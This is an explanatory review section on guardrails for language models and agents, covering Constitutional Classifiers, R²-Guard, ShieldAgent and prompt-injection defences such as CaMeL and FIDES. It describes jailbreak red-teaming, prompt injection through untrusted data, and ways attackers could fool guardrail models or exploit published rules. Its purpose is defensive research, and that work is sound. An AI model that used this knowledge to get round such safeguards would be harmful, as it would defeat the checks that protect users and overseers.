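A direct test would show people the same wrong answers, with supporting labels that either fit together or contradict each other, and count how many errors they notice. Half of the participants should also see the original input. If consistent labels make errors harder to notice only for participants who do not see the input, showing it to reviewers would be a simple remedy.

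## Do written rules protect language models and agents?

A program can check the rule "every cat is an animal" by comparing the scores for "cat" and "animal", but checking "do not help anyone make a chemical weapon" requires judging whether a piece of text would help. On a busy chatbot, only another model can make that judgement for every request, and an attacker can get around the rule by fooling that model.

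Text also has no agreed perturbation budget, because changing a few words can change the right answer. Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, built a test set of question pairs where this happens. In one pair, the first question is how to kill everyone with knives in a video game, and the second replaces the game with "the village". Translating a request into French, by contrast, changes nearly every word but not what the user is asking for. A certificate covering every text within a distance ε would therefore include texts that deserve different answers and miss many that deserve the same one.

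Developers can train a model to judge whether a rule applies, combine several such judgements through logic, or limit the rules to facts that code can check without understanding the text.

### Training classifiers from a list of rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a safeguard that Anthropic developed for its Claude chatbots. It takes four steps:

1. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts purifying certain chemicals.
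2. A language model without the usual safety training writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Other programs translate, paraphrase and vary these examples, and a model adds simulated attacks.
4. The developers train two classifiers on the results, together with a large pool of harmless text. One reads the user's request. The other reads the chatbot's answer as it appears, and after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

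Like the penalty λ · φ in an image classifier, the constitution is used only when training the classifiers. Its main advantage is flexibility, because developers can add a category to it, generate new examples and retrain.

The published results come from two versions of the system. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered them up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets detailed harmful answers to nearly every question in a field. After an estimated 4,720 hours of work, nobody had got answers to all ten test questions past the classifiers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this prototype refused requests much more often than later versions.

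The second version was more practical. It raised the share of requests refused on Anthropic's website by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of attacks, while the chatbot without classifiers blocked 14%. Those attacks were prepared in advance, so the strongest evidence that the classifiers can stop people who adjust their methods comes from the prototype, which had a high refusal rate.

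### How much better is the 2026 version?

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request. To reduce computation, they then added a lightweight classifier that screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges.

In the final version, a linear probe does this screening. It computes a weighted sum of signals that the chatbot's own network has already produced while writing the answer, so it needs almost no extra computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and for those exchanges the system used

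final score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

The table compares the four designs. A serious failure is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Added computation (first design = 100) | Serious failures found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
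| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage screening with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain. If the last design failed as often as the first, testers would find an average of 3.7 serious failures in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also guarded different chatbots, and the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that no defence is perfectly robust and that attackers usually develop new methods against defences that once worked.

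A refusal rate of 0.05% means that one request in 2,000 is refused. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but their re-creation of the older design had already reached 0.073%. The rate is also an average, and chemists and biologists may be refused more often than other users, because the probe, when tested separately, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did. A rate measured on ordinary traffic also doesn't include refusals that an attacker provokes on purpose.

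### Combining scores through logical rules

R²-Guard keeps the rules in the finished system. It takes scores from existing moderation models for categories such as "self-harm" and "self-harm instructions", and for "unsafe" overall. Weighted rules then connect the categories by stating that self-harm instructions are a kind of self-harm and that self-harm is unsafe. The system calculates the probability of "unsafe" by summing over possible worlds, as the sensing-reasoning pipeline does for road signs.

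In an invented example, the models score a request 0.8 for "self-harm" but only 0.4 for "unsafe", and the rule that self-harm is unsafe has a weight of 2. The combined probability of "unsafe" is 68%, so a system with a 50% threshold would block the request. If the attacker also lowers the "self-harm" score to 0.1, the probability falls to 42% and the request passes. The rule is true by definition, so the uncertainty comes from the learned scores.

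Kang and Li compared R²-Guard with an ensemble that uses the same moderation models but takes the highest category score. They measured AUPRC, which summarises how well a score separates unsafe from safe text over all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect score. Over six datasets, R²-Guard averaged 0.869 and the ensemble 0.816. The faster version of R²-Guard took 1.35 seconds per text, and the ensemble took 1.34. This is fairly good evidence that the reasoning step helps, although the ensemble does not learn how to combine the scores.

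The results under attack look much stronger. Across six sets of attacks, R²-Guard detected an average of 98.7% of harmful prompts and the ensemble 74.7%. But this test contained only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones each system would block. R²-Guard's scores may simply be higher in general, since both systems used a threshold of 50% and R²-Guard detected more prompts even before any attack, 100% compared with 88.3%.

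For one partly adaptive set of attacks, Kang and Li trained a smaller model to imitate R²-Guard and prepared the attacks on that copy. R²-Guard detected 97.3% of them, while the ensemble detected only 65.6%. The copy may have contained little information about the rules, as with the substitute for KEMLP, the road-sign system. A stronger test would attack the moderation models and the reasoning step together.

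In another test, language models rewrote the harmful prompts, and R²-Guard detected fewer of them. Kang and Li point out that some rewritten prompts were less harmful than the originals, as when "gun" became "water gun". If there is no limit on how much a prompt can change, a researcher has to read the new version to know whether the guardrail missed an attack or correctly accepted a harmless request.

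R²-Guard's rules also take work to write, because people have to define the categories and how they relate. But a developer can add a category without retraining the whole system, by adding a model for it and editing the rules.

### Checking an agent's actions against a policy

Agents follow longer rules than chatbots do, such as a company's policy on customer records. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract rules from such documents and translate them into temporal logic, which can express "always" and "until". The model also splits vague rules and merges duplicates, and experts may correct the result.

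Suppose one rule forbids an agent to delete a customer's record without the customer's consent. When the agent tries to delete a record, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules about deletion and has to establish whether the customer consented. It uses searches, moderation services and two small trained models to mark each such condition true or false. Program code then checks the rules. Finally, ShieldAgent weighs the rules and allows the action if

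P(action taken) − P(action not taken) ≥ ε

Here ε is a safety threshold that the user sets, not a perturbation budget. The code can apply the consent rule correctly and still allow the deletion if a model's output wrongly indicates that the customer consented.

The next table shows results averaged over two kinds of attack on web agents. False alarms are safe sequences of actions that the guardrail labels unsafe. GuardAgent is an earlier guardrail that also uses a language model.

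| Guardrail | Accuracy (%) | False alarms (%) | Seconds per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the whole policy | 74.6 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o checks rules one by one | 81.8 | 16.6 | 77.7 |
| GuardAgent | 83.1 | 12.5 | 60.5 |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1 | 4.8 | 32.5 |

The 11.3% gain reported in the paper matches the relative improvement over checking the rules one by one. The gain over GuardAgent is 8.0 percentage points. The attacks in this benchmark manipulated the agent and did not adapt to ShieldAgent, so the results do not measure how well ShieldAgent resists an attacker who tries to mislead the guardrail's own models.

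ShieldAgent did less well when it supervised an agent and gave it feedback on each step. Among completed tasks on GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share that followed the policy rose from 22.8% to 50.7%. Across six websites, the average rose from about 45% to 64%. These figures leave out uncompleted tasks, so they don't measure how much useful work the supervision prevented.

### Permissions that program code enforces

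Code can exactly enforce a rule that refers only to facts the code can observe, such as which tool an agent is about to use and where an email address came from. Developers use this approach against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Developers assume here that the user is trustworthy and the attacker controls only some of the data, whereas Constitutional Classifiers treat the user as a possible attacker. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the guiding principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

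*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, applies this principle. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting.

1. A "privileged" language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: read the messages, find the address, send the email.
2. An interpreter runs the program. It gives the messages to a "quarantined" language model, which extracts the address but cannot use any tools.
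3. The interpreter labels the address with its source and the people who may read it.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, written as ordinary Python code, that allows or refuses the call on the basis of the tool, its inputs and their labels.

An instruction hidden in the messages cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never receives them. The instruction might still make the quarantined model return a false address, but the label marks that address as untrusted, so the policy can block its use.

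CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, so they do not naturally express a requirement such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed". CaMeLoT adds a check on the complete program before it runs. A model checker, which is a program that explores every possible route through another program, tests rules such as

always( send money ⇒ neither the recipient nor the amount is untrusted )

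If a route breaks a rule, the privileged model receives a description of that route and tries to repair its plan. CaMeLoT finds such errors before the agent spends money on tools and model calls. To keep the check finite, CaMeLoT assumes a loop may repeat any number of times, so it can reject some safe plans.

### What the permissions cost

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured security and lost usefulness for FIDES, a related system from Microsoft. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text that combines the two documents. FIDES also hides untrusted data from the planning model, which can pass it between tools without reading it.

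The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) tasks. The table gives the number of successful injections, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark misjudged, and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
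| Ordinary, with policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks stopped every injection even in the ordinary agent, but they cut its average completion rate from 84% to 42%. Hiding untrusted data raised the rate to 50%. A better planning model also helped. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models date from 2024, so the loss may be smaller with newer ones.

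Some tasks fail by design. In several banking tasks, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, but an injection attack also works by getting the agent to follow instructions in the data it reads. The code cannot distinguish the two cases unless someone has marked the file as trusted.

The zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could come from data labelled as trusted. A company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. The zeros also leave out attacks that only change the wording of a text. An email could make the quarantined model write an empty summary, and the code would correctly allow the agent to send it, because judging the quality of the content is still left to a learned model.

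*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports a harsher test of another enforcement system. To simulate an attacker with full control of the model, the researchers inserted the attacker's tool calls directly. Across 609 task-attack pairs, 18 attacks still succeeded. Enforcement outside the model can contain a fully compromised model, but only when the policy forbids the attacker's intended action.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as a design that stops nearly all AgentDojo injections with comparable task performance. Tallam and Miller, who work for the security firm SentinelAI and propose their own additions to CaMeL, are more critical in *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). They put its completion rate at 67%, say that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and warn that an organisation with hundreds of tools would struggle to keep its policies consistent.

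Developers can save work by letting a language model write the policies, but this relies again on the learned judgement that the code was meant to replace. *Progent* (2025) describes rules that allow or forbid an agent's tool calls. A model can draft these rules for each request and update them after seeing a tool's results. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that such updates may loosen the rules if the results contain an attacker's text.

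Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restrict. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to them by fixing a plan with all its branches in advance, but a learned model still has to read the screen and identify which branch applies. In agents that keep information between requests, an injection stored during one request can affect a later one. *SPA* (2026) keeps the labels between requests, and its tests again show a trade-off between security and usefulness.

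### Does it matter if attackers read the rules?

Anthropic published its constitutions in full but withheld some details of the system for security. Attackers can learn from the constitutions which subjects are restricted, most of which they could guess, but not which harmful texts the classifiers fail to recognise. The classifiers' weights would be far more useful to an attacker, and the developers can replace those by retraining, so publishing the constitutions while keeping the weights secret fits Kerckhoffs' principle quite well. Publication also lets users see what the system is supposed to refuse.

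R²-Guard's rules reveal more, because they show which category scores an attacker has to lower together. MKA used the constraint loss φ in the same way against image classifiers. Keeping the rules' weights secret would add little protection, since Kang and Li can learn them from simulated scores without real examples, and an attacker who knows the rules could do the same. The attacker would still have to work out which changes to the text lower the scores.

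An attacker can learn from ShieldAgent's policy which conditions would make an action acceptable. This matters most if the attacker can influence the evidence for those conditions, for example by controlling the website the agent visits.

Permissions enforced by code depend least on secrecy. Costa and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model, its instructions and the descriptions of its tools. If the data is labelled correctly, no wording can make untrusted data trusted. But an attacker can search a published policy for harmful actions that it allows by mistake, so the policy has to be complete as well as correct.

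### Which lessons from image classifiers carry over?

A rule still works only if the attacker has not corrupted the evidence it uses. In the power grid, that evidence came from protected meters, and in CaMeL and FIDES it comes from labels that record where data originated. R²-Guard and ShieldAgent have no such protected evidence if the attacker can influence every text that their models read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* says general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models, and recommends building agents that can do less.

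The contradiction test for photographs only partly applies to language models. R²-Guard can use conflicts between its categories, which may show that a moderation model has made an error. But a chatbot's harmful answer may be accurate and consistent, so the absence of conflict does not show that the answer is safe.

Tramèr's proof about detectors and classifiers doesn't apply to language models without a suitable measure of distance between texts. Researchers therefore measure an attack by the harm it achieves and the effort it takes. Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it has at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, and they report how many hours testers needed to find a failure. In the test of their final design, the only serious failure took 30 hours to find. This figure depends on the testers' skill, pay and tools, and it sets no lower limit on the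 time the next attacker will need, particularly if the attacker can automate the search.
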